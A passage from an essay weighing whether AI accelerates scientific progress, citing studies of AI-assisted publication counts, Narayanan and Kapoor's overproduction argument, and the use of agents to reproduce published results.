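A recent study gives some support to the worry about the collective effect. *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (Physics World, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 41 million papers. It found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and had more impact, but that the range of topics studied across science shrank by almost 5%. Ambitious scientists may be the first to adopt AI, so the threefold difference is probably not all due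 to AI.

*GenAI is already boosting scientific output we should embrace it* (ProMarket, 2026) reports that social and behavioural scientists who use generative AI publish substantially more papers with no decline in quality. This addresses the concern that AI will produce many bad papers, but good papers also compete for readers' attention.

A more basic reply is that problems may get harder as a field advances, so that it takes ever more papers and people to keep progress steady. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this fully explains the history, because new tools and new fields keep opening up easier problems. The figures they cite fit both difficulty and overproduction as explanations, but the two have opposite implications for AI. More research effort still produces more progress if difficulty is the cause, but it could make matters worse if the cause is overproduction.

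Their objection is weaker when the outcome being measured was already a goal before AI arrived. A more accurate three-day hurricane forecast is progress regardless of how many papers it took. So is a proof that mathematicians had wanted for decades, though critics dispute how much understanding comes with it. The objection applies fully to counts of papers, predicted crystals and drug candidates, which also tend to produce the largest estimated speed-ups.

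AI could also ease the bottleneck by doing some of the reading and checking. In the example of the 3,000 papers, a filter that tripled a scientist's chance of picking an important one would mean two important papers a year instead of two in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could help to find errors, and their own group at Princeton built CORE-Bench to encourage the development of agents that reproduce published results. Agents have now solved it, so journals could use them to check the code behind many computational papers before a reviewer reads them. But agents can't check results if the data are missing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data, and 93% of those authors failed to do so.
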